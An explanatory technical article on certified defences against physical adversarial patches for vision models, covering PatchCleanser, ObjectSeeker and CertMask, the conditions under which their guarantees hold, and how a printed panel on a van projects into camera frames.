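# Patch certificates for images and adversarial patterns printed in the real world

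## What a patch certificate promises and how a printed pattern becomes pixels

An adversarial patch is a pattern that makes a computer vision model give a wrong answer when the pattern appears in a picture. An image classifier takes a whole picture and returns one label, such as "van". An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, so it can locate a van on the left and a cyclist on the right. Both are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. A patch certificate is a mathematical proof, for one model and one image, that the model's answer stays the same whatever anyone puts inside a bounded region of that image.

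Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) named and demonstrated the attack in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier VGG16 classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, it classified the photo as "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the sticker, they pasted a draft pattern into many photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusted its colours step by step to raise the average score for "toaster". An attacker can print the finished pattern on an ordinary colour printer and use it without knowing anything about the scene.

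Patches get separate treatment because an attacker can use one in the field by placing a sticker. Most earlier attacks changed every pixel of an image by a tiny amount. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* that to do this in the field, an attacker would have to alter everything in the camera's view or break into the system.

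The first defences tried to find the patch and clean it up before classification. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested two of them in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, using patches of 42 by 42 pixels. Against an attacker who ignored the defence, the protected classifiers kept 78% and 56% accuracy. When the attacker designed the patch with the clean-up step in mind, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%. Results like these motivate the search for a proof that covers every possible pattern.

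The running example is a small van with a printed panel, 60 cm square, on its rear door. A car is approaching from behind, and a model in that car should label every frame from its camera "van".

### The promise as a formula

Write the image as x, a grid of pixel values between 0 and 1. Describe a region by a second grid P of the same size, which holds 1 for pixels inside the region and 0 for pixels outside. The certificate comes with a stated set of such regions, for instance every square of 32 by 32 pixels, wherever it sits. The images an attacker can produce from x are then

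A(x) = { (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ x′ : P any region in the set, x′ any image }

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term keeps x as it was outside the region. The second fills the region from x′, which the attacker chooses freely. A patch certificate for a defended model g at the image x is a proof that g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x). Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, and Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, both state the threat this way, apart from a swap of the 0s and 1s.

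In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-pixel square patch has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. At each position, the patch holds 3,072 colour values, and with 256 levels per value it can be filled in more than 10^7000 ways. These are too many to test one by one, so a certificate has to rely on an argument that covers all of them together.

Chiang and colleagues produced the first patch certificate using bound propagation. For one position of the square, they gave every pixel inside it the interval from 0 to 1 and every pixel outside it its actual value. They carried these limits through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label was at least as high as the highest possible score for every other label, no pattern at that position could change the model's answer. They then repeated the calculation for each remaining position. Later defences mostly provide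 the same guarantee by blanking out blocks of pixels and comparing the model's answers.

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the model and the defence in full and chooses the patch's position last. A certificate for squares also covers every smaller shape that fits inside one of them, as Chiang and colleagues note, so a round sticker needs no separate proof. But the formula allows only one region per image, so two panels at opposite corners of the van's door need either a region big enough to hold both or a certificate written for two patches. For a detector, "the answer" must also be defined, and the existing guarantee mostly concerns whether a patch can hide an object that the model would otherwise find.

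*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies certified detection, a weaker guarantee with a similar name. The proof guarantees a warning whenever a patch has done harm to a certified image, but it does not guarantee the right answer. The car behind the van may get a warning that something is wrong with the picture instead of the label "van", and an attacker who is content with that can trigger the warning on every frame.

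### Certified accuracy

A certificate applies to a single image, so to compare defences, researchers run the certification procedure over a labelled test set. They report certified accuracy, the share of all test images that the defended model labels correctly and that also carry a certificate. PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, for one square patch covering 2% of the pixels anywhere in the image. Its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy with no patch present, was 83.9%, so about 22 of every 100 test images were labelled correctly but not certified.

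Certified accuracy depends heavily on the size of the square. In their MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues measured PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and found certified accuracy of 63.5% for 16-pixel squares and 53.4% for 32-pixel squares, while clean accuracy barely changed. A 32-pixel square covers almost exactly 2% of a 224-pixel image. The newer *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracy up to 13.4% above PatchCleanser's.

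Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true accuracy under attack. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof method can be too coarse to show it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete. Accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried is an upper bound, so the true accuracy lies between the two.

The 62.1% figure is not the chance that a given camera frame is safe. Xiang and colleagues write in the PatchCleanser paper that they do not aim to guarantee correctness for individual images in the wild. Their certification procedure needs the true label, which is known for test images but not for frames captured on the road. ImageNet photographs also show different things, whereas consecutive frames of one van from a moving camera are nearly identical. If the certificate fails on one frame, it will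 probably fail on the next dozen, so an average over unrelated photographs is a poor guide to any single encounter with a van.

### From ink to model input

The formula starts from an array of numbers, but the attacker starts from a sheet of paper. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) divide the process linking the two into manufacturing, which turns a digital pattern into an object, and re-sampling, in which a camera turns the object back into a digital pattern. For the panel on the van, the steps are roughly as follows.

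Ink and paper are the first source of distortion, and a large one. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each printed colour with the intended one. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid, and the median error was 14.4 on a colour-difference scale where around 1 is just visible. Lighting then changes the pattern's appearance further, since the panel may sit in shade, face a low sun or, if the sheet is glossy, reflect a patch of glare.

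Projection through the lens turns the square panel into a four-sided shape whose width in pixels grows as the distance shrinks. Lens blur and motion blur spread the light from each point over neighbouring pixels, and detail finer than a pixel averages out. In the aerial study by Shrestha and colleagues, the two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide at 5.6 cm of ground per pixel. The digital pattern was 256 dots wide, so about seven dots fall across the width of each pixel.

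Each photodiode in the camera's sensor collects light during the exposure and then outputs a reading for one pixel, as *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes. The reading includes some random noise. In an ordinary colour camera, each reading measures only red, green or blue light because a colour filter covers each photodiode.

What follows is computation inside the camera. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the usual order:

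- demosaicing, which fills in the two missing colours at each pixel
- noise removal
- white balance and colour correction
- tone mapping, which squeezes the range of brightness
- sharpening
- compression

According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), the sharpening step must avoid overshoot at edges, and the last step rounds every value to 8 bits before lossy compression such as JPEG. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) names noise removal and demosaicing as the main sources of distortion in its camera pipeline, where JPEG compression at quality 90 adds more artefacts.

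Finally, the system resizes the frame to the model's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. The certified region is measured in pixels of this resized image. If the system crops a 720-pixel square from the camera frame and shrinks it to 224 pixels a side, a certified region 32 pixels wide corresponds to a width of about 103 pixels on the sensor.

### Why the values inside the region do not matter

Most of these steps make an attack harder, and much of the research on physical patches is about designing patterns that still work after them. Wang and colleagues even compare types of paper and models of camera. None of this matters for a patch certificate, provided it happens inside the certified region, because the proof covers every x′. That includes a panel with faded ink, one with half its area in shadow, one that glare has turned white, and one with scattered noise and compression artefacts,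 so none of these effects needs to be modelled. The certificate also covers patterns that no printer can make. If the attacker replaced the panel with a video screen of the same size and changed the picture on every frame, the guarantee on each frame would be the same.

The guarantee is this broad because it allows any pixel values in the patch, and not every method that deals with patches does so. Nakagawa and colleagues divide the image into fixed groups of pixels, let the attacker alter a limited number of groups, and cap the total change within each group at ε. For a proof of that kind, the ink's contrast with the van's paint and the brightness of the glare matter, because either could push the change in a group above ε.

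A shadow across the panel and the surrounding bodywork belongs to x, even though it changes pixels outside the region, because it would be there without the print. The same is true of fog, rain on the lens and a badly chosen exposure, provided the print did not cause them. The comparison must therefore be with the clean counterpart, the frame the camera would have taken at the same moment and from the same pose without the printed pattern, and not with a photograph of the same van from last week.

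### Two conditions in the field

*Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues on perception in autonomous vehicles, states that when an attacker attaches a printed patch to a scene, the images a camera captures of that scene belong to A(x). The survey gives no argument for this claim, which is not true of every print and every camera.

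Let y be the frame the car's camera really takes and x its clean counterpart. Suppose y and x agree at every pixel outside some region P from the certificate's set. Then

y = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ y

because outside P the two frames are equal, and inside P the right-hand side simply copies y. This has the form of a member of A(x), with y itself in the role of x′. So y is in A(x), and if the certificate holds at x, then g(y) = g(x).

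The derivation used two conditions, which together are enough for the certificate to cover the frame. The containment condition is that every pixel the print changes lies inside one certified region. The clean-frame condition is that the certificate holds for the frame's clean counterpart. If either condition fails, the certificate guarantees nothing about the frame, though the model may still get it right.

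The certificate's square must contain every pixel the panel changes, even slightly, so the panel fitting inside it isn't enough. Shrestha and colleagues build their simulated frames with a formula much like the certificate's, (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ c, where c is the printed pattern after all its losses. Their α can take values between 0 and 1, while the certificate's is either 0 or 1. A pixel at the panel's edge with α = 0.1 is 90% original surface and 10% printed pattern, but it still counts as changed under the certificate, so the square has to include it.

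In a simulation, the pixels where α is zero stay exactly as they were. A real camera changes a strip of pixels around the printed outline, because light from print and paint mixes before the camera blurs, sharpens and compresses the image. White balance and exposure can also depend on the whole picture, so a large bright panel might change pixels throughout the image.

The clean-frame condition is also awkward because it concerns a picture that does not exist. The panel was on the door when the shutter opened. A five-second approach at 30 frames a second produces 150 frames, and nobody has a clean counterpart for any of them. Researchers can photograph a substitute in the laboratory, but none exists for frames captured on the road. Shrestha and colleagues photographed model vehicles with and without a decal from a single pose, so that lighting and automatic exposure were the same within each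 pair. They count an attack as successful only if the model had found the vehicle in the clean picture. Even that clean picture is only a substitute, because two exposures never have identical noise, and two real photographs will differ slightly at pixels the decal never touched.

A certificate at y proves that images near y get the same answer as y. It does not show that the answer is correct or that y is free of attack, and an attacked image can carry a certificate for its wrong label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They were writing about changes of bounded size, but this part of their argument does not depend on the bound. The problem affects the normal use of certificates against small whole-image changes, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes as applying the test to each incoming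 image, altered or not, and trusting the answer if it passes.

For patches, some of this loss can be recovered. If y and x differ only inside one region, then x is also a patched version of y, so a certificate at y covers x. Zhou and colleagues build MRCert on this relation. They have to assume that every image arriving in the field is either clean or a patched neighbour of a clean one, which is the containment condition again. The certified label is also correct only if the model classifies x correctly. If the model would mistake the van without the patch for a bus, the certificate protects the wrong label, "bus".

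In the van example, the two conditions limit an approach at both ends. Suppose the camera has a field of view of just under 60 degrees and the system scales its frames to 224 pixels across. An object w metres wide at a distance of d metres then spans about 200 × w/d pixels. The panel fills a 32-pixel square at 3.75 m, and containment fails at any shorter distance.

At the far end, the problem is the van's size in the clean frame. If the back of the van is 1.8 m square, it shrinks to 32 pixels at 11.25 m, and beyond that distance a certified region can cover all of it. A(x) then includes a picture of an empty road. A certificate would require the model to answer "van" on that picture too, which would make the model useless. So with this region size a guarantee is possible only between 3.75 m and 11.25 m. The real interval must be shorter, because blur widens the changed area at the near end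 and the model needs more than a sliver of the van left uncovered at the far end. Smaller regions move both limits further from the camera, but the far limit stays three times the near one because the van is three times as wide as the panel.

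## Masking certificates: PatchCleanser for classifiers and ObjectSeeker for detectors

Masking defences blank out different blocks of the picture in turn and run the model on each masked copy. The blocks are placed so that at least one hides the panel, wherever it is in the frame. If the defender knew where the panel was, a single mask would be enough, because a van with a grey square on its rear door still looks like a van. The harder problem is to work out which of the answers came from a picture with none of the attacker's pixels left. PatchCleanser solves this for image classifiers, and ObjectSeeker, from the same group at Princeton, solves a version of it for object detectors.

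### Choosing the masks

PatchCleanser uses a fixed set of square masks. Xiang and colleagues require the set to be covering, meaning that for every region where the certificate allows a patch, at least one mask contains the whole region. One mask for every possible position would meet this requirement, but a 24-pixel mask has about 40,000 positions on a 224-pixel image, and the classifier would have to run once for each. PatchCleanser therefore uses fewer, larger masks and moves them across the image in bigger steps.

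A short argument along one axis shows how large they must be. Let p be the width of the patch, m the width of a mask, and s the stride, meaning the distance between the starting points of neighbouring masks. One mask starts at pixel 0 and the next at pixel s. A patch that starts at pixel s lies inside the next mask. A patch that starts one pixel earlier sticks out of that mask on the left, so the mask at pixel 0 has to contain it. This patch ends at pixel s + p − 2, and the mask ends at pixel m − 1. The patch therefore fits if

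m ≥ p + s − 1

and PatchCleanser takes the smallest mask that satisfies this. The stride depends on how many masks per axis the defender can afford. For k masks on an image n pixels wide, s is (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up.

A 32-pixel patch can take 193 positions along each axis of a 224-pixel image. With six masks per axis, the stride is 193/6, rounded up to 33, and each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last moved back from 165 so that it ends at the edge of the image. Using the same six starting points vertically gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image. For about 95% of the possible patch positions, exactly one mask covers the whole patch.

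Fewer masks make the defence faster but weaker. With two masks per axis, the same rule gives a stride of 97 pixels and a mask 128 pixels wide, which hides a third of the picture. Xiang and colleagues report a fast configuration that takes 79 milliseconds per image instead of 672, but certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from 62.2% to 44.3%.

### Two rounds of masking

In the first round, PatchCleanser covers part of the image with each of 36 masks in turn and runs the classifier on each masked image. If all 36 labels agree, as they usually do on a clean image, it returns that label and stops.

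If the labels disagree, PatchCleanser takes the most frequent one as the majority label and checks each mask that gave a different, minority label. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies the resulting pictures. If all 36 new labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise it discards the minority label and goes on to the next mask. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

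Suppose the panel on the van makes the classifier answer "bus" on 34 of the masked frames and "tram" on one, and it answers "van" only when the mask hides the panel. A simple vote would return "bus". PatchCleanser might test "tram" first. When one of the second masks hides the panel, the label changes to "van", so PatchCleanser discards "tram". When it tests "van", the panel is already hidden, and the second masks only cover other parts of the van. All 36 second-round labels are "van", so PatchCleanser returns "van".

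### The proof

The example assumed that the classifier recognises an ordinary van with any two masks over it, but a mask over the lights and number plate could make the classifier output "caravan". To certify an image, PatchCleanser therefore applies every possible pair of masks to the clean image and requires the correct label each time. Xiang and colleagues call this property two-mask correctness. With 36 masks, there are 666 different pictures to check, including the 36 in which both masks coincide.

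Let x be the clean image, y its true label, and z any attacked version of it in A(x). Write f(z; a, b) for the label that the undefended classifier gives to z with masks a and b blanked out. Let c be a mask that contains the patch. Blanking out c removes every pixel where z and x differ, so

f(z; c, b) = f(x; c, b) = y for every mask b.

This includes b = c, where only one mask is in place. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

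- **The first-round labels all agree.** One of them is f(z; c, c) = y, so the shared label is y.
- **A minority label from some mask a passes the second round.** One of the second-round labels is f(z; a, c) = y, so if they all agree, they are all y.
- **No minority label passes, and PatchCleanser returns the majority label.** If that label were wrong, then c would have led to a minority label, y. Its second-round labels f(z; c, b) would all have been y, so it would have passed, and PatchCleanser would never have reached this step.

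These 666 checks cover every pattern the attacker could print because none of them involves a pattern. The checks require the clean image, but MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, does not.

### When the print is wider than 32 pixels

The proof uses the patch size only when it assumes that the mask c exists. Suppose the panel appears 40 pixels wide and 40 high, as it would with the camera 3 m behind the van. A 64-pixel mask that starts at pixel a contains the panel only if the panel starts between a and a + 24. Since the masks are mostly 33 pixels apart, some starting points are missed, and 150 of the 185 possible ones on each axis work. The panel needs a working starting point on both axes, so some mask covers it at 66% of its positions and no mask does at the other 34%. Ignoring the edges of the image and the closer spacing of the last two masks would put the uncovered share at 43%.

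The proof fails at those uncovered positions but still holds at the covered ones, with the same 666 checks, because it works for any print that fits inside one of the masks. The uncovered share rises from 4% for a 33-pixel square to 67% for a 48-pixel square and almost 100% for a 64-pixel square.

An attack at an uncovered position may still fail. Even at the worst position, the best-placed mask hides all of the 40-pixel print except a strip at most four pixels wide along one or two sides. The attacker would need a pattern whose visible strips change the label, or disturb the second round enough for a wrong label to win. Whether such a pattern exists depends on the classifier, so it can't be calculated from these sizes alone.

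A defender can prepare for a larger printed patch by using larger masks. The rule gives a stride of 31 pixels and a mask of 70 for 40-pixel squares, and a stride of 27 and a mask of 90 for 64-pixel squares. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, clean accuracy barely fell, but certified accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 46.1% for 64-pixel squares. With the same masks, certified accuracy for 32-pixel squares is also 46.1%, because the certification test depends only on the masks.

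Large masks also make the clean-frame condition harder to meet. In the van example, a 32-pixel region set the far limit at 11.25 m. PatchCleanser has to recognise the van behind 64-pixel masks, each of which can hide the rear from 5.6 m onwards. Between 5.6 m and 11.25 m, a certificate depends partly on how the van lines up with the masks.

### PatchCleanser's results

PatchCleanser achieved the 62.1% certified accuracy for a square covering 2% of an ImageNet picture with a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. With ResNet, an older type of network, certified accuracy was 53.0%, although clean accuracy was only 2.3 points lower. The networks differ more in how well they classify partly hidden pictures than whole ones. Xiang and colleagues prepared all of them for masking by blanking out two random 128-pixel squares in each training picture.

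The figure was a large advance over PatchGuard, the best earlier method in the paper's comparison, which certified 26.0% on the same test with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. PatchGuard and several other early certificates, including one based on randomized cropping, rely on networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. This limits both what a patch can corrupt and what the network can recognise. PatchCleanser changes only the input, so it works with any classifier.

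A certificate for square patches can fail to cover long, thin prints. A strip of 5 by 100 pixels has less than half the area of a 32-pixel square, but doesn't fit inside one. Xiang and colleagues therefore added masks of other shapes. They showed that any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image fits inside at least one of six larger rectangles, and ran PatchCleanser with masks for all six. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for 1% squares alone.

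PatchCleanser can also handle two separate patches, but it must then apply masks in pairs, and the certification test must try every combination of four masks. On the same number of pictures, it certified 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against a single 2% square, so splitting the same area between two places helps the attacker.

The default version takes 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor. At 30 frames a second, about 20 frames pass in that time. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some of the frames or spreading the masked pictures over several processors.

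Their main evaluation uses standard image collections and no printed patches, so it takes the containment condition for granted.

### ObjectSeeker's masks

A detector returns a list of boxes, not a single label that can be compared across the masked images, and a mask that hides the patch may also hide some of the objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) focuses on hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object.

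ObjectSeeker draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blanks out everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. This gives 120 masked pictures. Whatever the shape of a patch, a vertical line just to its left provides a mask that hides the patch and everything to its right. Lines on the other three sides work the same way.

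ObjectSeeker's construction does not depend on the size of the patch. If the patch grows from 32 to 40 pixels, the nearest usable line may be one step further out, leaving slightly less of the image visible. With PatchCleanser, by contrast, once the patch exceeds the size the masks were designed for, there are some positions where no mask fully covers it.

The drawback is that each mask hides far more than the patch. The panel on the van takes up the middle third of the rear. A mask that covers the panel from one side also covers everything on that side of it, leaving at most a strip 60 cm wide on the other side. The detector has to recognise a van from that strip, or from a similar strip above or below the panel.

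The masked pictures also produce many duplicate boxes, and some of these cover only part of an object. To merge them, ObjectSeeker first runs the detector on the full picture and keeps all the boxes it finds. It then discards every box from a masked picture if a full-picture box with the same label covers more than 60% of its area. Finally, it groups the remaining boxes by overlap and replaces each group with the union of its boxes.

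On a clean picture, the full-picture boxes account for almost all the boxes from the masked pictures, so the output barely changes. For the detector YOLOR on VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, average precision fell from 94.3% to 92.9%. Average precision is a standard score that is lowered by missed objects and false boxes. During a hiding attack, the full-picture box for the van is missing, so the boxes from the masked pictures are kept and the van reappears in the output.

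### The overlap test

An attacker who knows all this could try to use the pattern to create a false "van" box in the full picture, placed so that ObjectSeeker discards the good box from a masked picture during merging. The certificate limits the damage from this attack by comparing areas.

Let B be the true box around the object. Let D be a box with the right label that the detector finds when a mask hides the whole patch. The attacker has no influence over D. If ObjectSeeker discards D, some full-picture box with the same label covers more than 60% of D. Part of that overlap may lie off the object, but no more than the part of D that lies outside B. The rest must lie on the object. With |D| for the area of D and τ for the 60% threshold, the full-picture box covers more than

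(τ|D| − |D outside B|) / |B|

of the object. If ObjectSeeker keeps D, or merges it into a larger box, the coverage is at least as high. To certify an object, the procedure goes through every patch region in the stated set. For each one, it looks for a mask that hides the region and a box D for which this expression exceeds a chosen threshold T.

Suppose the van's true box has an area of 10,000 pixels, and the best masked picture yields a box with 3,000 pixels on the van and 500 off it. The expression is then (0.6 × 3,500 − 500)/10,000 = 0.16. If the same holds for every patch region in the set, no patch in those regions can stop ObjectSeeker from returning a "van" box covering more than 16% of the van.

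The main results use T = 0, which makes the guarantee weak. The output must contain a box with the right label that overlaps the object, but the overlap may be a small corner. The box may also be far too large, because the measure doesn't penalise area outside the object. A "van" box around the entire picture would count. From that box, the car behind could detect the van, but perhaps not its position or distance. The certificate also doesn't rule out extra boxes around objects that don't exist.

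Xiang and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which the returned box and the true box must share more than half the area they cover together. For patches far from the object, this version certified about 50% of the objects in VOC and about 40% in COCO, a harder collection with 80 kinds of object.

### Patches on, near and far from the object

The results depend strongly on where the attacker can place the patch. Xiang and colleagues count a patch as on the object if any of its pixels falls inside the object's box. It is far from the object if the gap between them is more than 10% of the image's height and width, and near otherwise.

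Their measure is certified recall, the share of all labelled objects that pass the overlap test. They first set the detector to find 80% of the objects in clean VOC pictures and 60% in clean COCO pictures. The table gives certified recall in per cent for one square patch covering 1% of the picture, with T = 0. YOLOR and Swin are the detectors inside the defences.

| Defence and detector | VOC: far | VOC: near | VOC: on | COCO: far | COCO: near | COCO: on |
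|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| DetectorGuard, Swin | 31.2 | 23.0 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

DetectorGuard was the only earlier certified defence against hiding attacks. It raises an alarm instead of recovering the object, and it doesn't protect the label. ObjectSeeker's figures are higher even though its guarantee is stronger. DetectorGuard needs much less computation, though, and it certified more objects when the computing budget was below 20 times that of the plain detector.

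The panel on the van, a sticker on a road sign and a print on a shirt all belong in the "on" columns. With YOLOR on VOC, ObjectSeeker certifies 18.0% of objects when the patch is on the object, less than a quarter of those the detector finds in clean pictures. Xiang and colleagues also found that certified recall against a patch anywhere in the picture equals certified recall against a patch on the object, so the "far" columns matter only if something stops the attacker from reaching the object.

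Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changed the results for far and near patches but lowered those for patches on the object. The patch's shape made little difference. With two patches of 0.5% each, the result for patches on the object was 5.1%, which is an estimate rather than a certificate because the test used only a small sample of the possible pairs of positions.

### Running the defence and certifying it

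The ObjectSeeker paper uses "patch-agnostic" only to describe running the defence. A car can run ObjectSeeker without anyone deciding how large a patch might be. Certification always requires a stated set of patches, because the procedure checks them one by one. No certificate can cover patches of every size, since a large enough patch hides the object completely.

PatchCleanser needs the patch size both to build its masks and to certify its predictions. If its operators decide that 40-pixel prints are a realistic threat, they have to change the masks. ObjectSeeker's operators can leave the system unchanged and recalculate its certified recall for the larger prints.

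ObjectSeeker's main evaluation, like PatchCleanser's, uses existing photographs and no printed patches. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model lighting or the limits of printing, and they conclude that their certificate is overcautious about physical attacks. They are right about the patch's colours and patterns but not about its extent, because a print that changes pixels outside the stated region violates the containment condition.

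### CertMask and later work on detectors

CertMask (2025) removes PatchCleanser's second round. Lyu and colleagues instead place the masks more densely, so that several of them, six in the main experiments, cover the patch wherever it is. If all the masked pictures get the same label, CertMask returns it. If they disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label, on the assumption that it came from the six masks that cover the patch. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

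Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask reaches 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The two figures are not directly comparable, because CertMask's four theorems address only when a mask contains a patch and how many masks the defence needs. None of them proves that the vote returns the right label, which is the subject of most of PatchCleanser's proof.

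The voting rule as described could also return the wrong label. Suppose six masks hide the panel and lead to "van", a seventh hides most of it and also leads to "van", and all the others lead to "bus". No label appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns "bus". An attacker may or may not be able to produce such a split on a real network, but a certificate would have to rule it out.

CertMask's reported certified accuracy probably measures how often the classifier stays correct with a single mask in place. For 3% squares, it is 78.6% both when only one mask is sure to contain the patch and when CertMask uses each of those masks six times. A repeated mask gives the same label every time, so repetition can't make the vote safer. Staying correct with a single mask is a weaker requirement than PatchCleanser's test with two masks, and would by itself give higher percentages.

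The claimed saving in computing time is also doubtful. The number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of masks in CertMask and, in the worst case, with the square of that number in PatchCleanser, but CertMask needs many more masks. In the 2% setting, its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser uses 36 and classifies at most 666 different masked pictures. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant of PatchCleanser whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of masks, with the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy. CertMask's experiments, like those of the two older defences, use benchmark images and no printed patches.

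Zhou and colleagues use "certified detection" to mean warnings about patches, not object detection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences for object detectors. It describes certified defences as dependent on strict assumptions about the attacker and limited to patch sizes and numbers fixed in advance. ObjectSeeker's certificates do assume a fixed patch size, but the running system does not, because its masks suit a patch of any size. Both are limited to a fixed number of patches. If there are two prints on opposite sides of the van's rear, a single mask that hides both also hides everything between them, so ObjectSeeker has to combine its masks in pairs.

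## A printed square seen from a moving camera: can perspective carry it outside the certified region?

Both masking defences issue certificates for patches of a stated size in pixels, but the panel on the van has no fixed size in pixels. Its image grows as the car approaches, tilts when the camera rolls and changes shape when viewed from the side. For a flat panel and an ideal lens, perspective can break the containment condition only by making the panel's outline in the picture too big for the certified region, because nothing printed on the panel can appear outside that outline. The pixel sizes below are original calculations, not published measurements.

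### Distance and size in pixels

The simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, treats the lens as a single point that all light passes through. For an object that faces the camera squarely,

width in pixels = focal length × width in metres / distance in metres

The focal length, given here in pixels, sets how strongly the camera magnifies. The distance is the depth, measured along the direction the camera points rather than along a straight line from the camera to the object. *Camera Calibration and 3D Reconstruction*, part of the documentation for the OpenCV software library, gives the same rule for single points, which is to divide the sideways position by the depth and then multiply by the focal length.

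A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a field of view of about 53 degrees. A square region covering 2% of this frame is 141 pixels a side. Seen face on, the 60 cm panel is 10 pixels wide at 60 m, 60 pixels at 10 m and 150 pixels at 4 m. It becomes wider than the region at about 4.2 m. The limit was 3.75 m in the earlier example because that example assumed a slightly wider field of view, which makes the panel appear smaller at any given distance.

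The attack also tends to get stronger at close range, where the guarantee no longer applies. *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021) varied the distance between camera and patch and found that patches that looked larger worked better, even within the range of distances used to design them. The paper suggests that this is because a larger patch shows more detail, fills more of the picture and hides more of the real object.

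### Why the print stays inside its outline

The mapping from a flat sheet to its picture is a homography. If X and Y are positions on the sheet, the horizontal position in the picture is

u = (h₁₁X + h₁₂Y + h₁₃) / (h₃₁X + h₃₂Y + h₃₃)

and the vertical position has the same denominator. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, describe the denominator as a correction for depth. They also note that a homography maps straight lines to straight lines, so the four straight edges of the panel become the four straight edges of its outline.

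A short argument shows that everything between those edges stays between them. Let corner i of the panel have sideways position xᵢ and depth zᵢ. Any point on the panel is a weighted average of the corners, with weights λᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. Its horizontal position in the picture, measured from the centre, is

f × (Σ λᵢxᵢ) / (Σ λᵢzᵢ) = Σ μᵢ × (f xᵢ/zᵢ), where μᵢ = λᵢzᵢ / Σ λⱼzⱼ

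Each f xᵢ/zᵢ is the horizontal position of a corner in the picture. If every depth is positive, the new weights μᵢ are also never negative and add up to 1, and the same weights give the vertical position. Every printed dot therefore lands at a weighted average of the four projected corners, inside the outline. *Real Projective Iterated Function Systems* (Barnsley and Vince, 2010) proves a more general result about how such mappings act on convex hulls.

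Perspective squeezes the pattern within the square's outline, which can make an attack fail, but the certificate already holds for any pixel values there. To check that the square stays inside the certified region, a defender only needs to track its four corners.

The argument fails if any part of the print is at zero depth or behind the camera. At zero depth the denominator is zero and the point goes to infinity. This is avoided if no point in the convex hull of the print goes to infinity. *The Chiral Domain of a Camera Arrangement* (2020) gives Hartley's term for such a mapping, "quasi-affine".

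The defender has to discard everything behind the camera before projecting the corners of a printed object, or the box around the projected corners can miss the part that is visible. Suppose a long roadside banner runs parallel to the car's path, 2 m to the right of the camera, from 10 m ahead to 1 m behind. The formula puts the far end 200 pixels to the right of the picture's centre and the end behind the camera 2,000 pixels to the left. A box around those two points covers the picture from its left-hand edge to 200 pixels right of centre, but the visible part of the banner runs from there to the right-hand edge.

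### Rolling and turning the panel

PatchCleanser's usual certified regions are upright squares. If the panel is rotated in the image by an angle ρ of up to 90 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is wider than the panel by a factor of cos ρ + sin ρ. A rotation of 5 degrees adds 8%, so the panel stops fitting in the 141-pixel region when the camera is 4.6 m away instead of 4.2 m. At 45 degrees the factor is 1.41, and the limit is 6 m. Rotation doesn't change the panel's area in pixels, so a print covering 1% of the frame can need a region covering 2%. An attacker can cause this by sticking the panel on at an angle.

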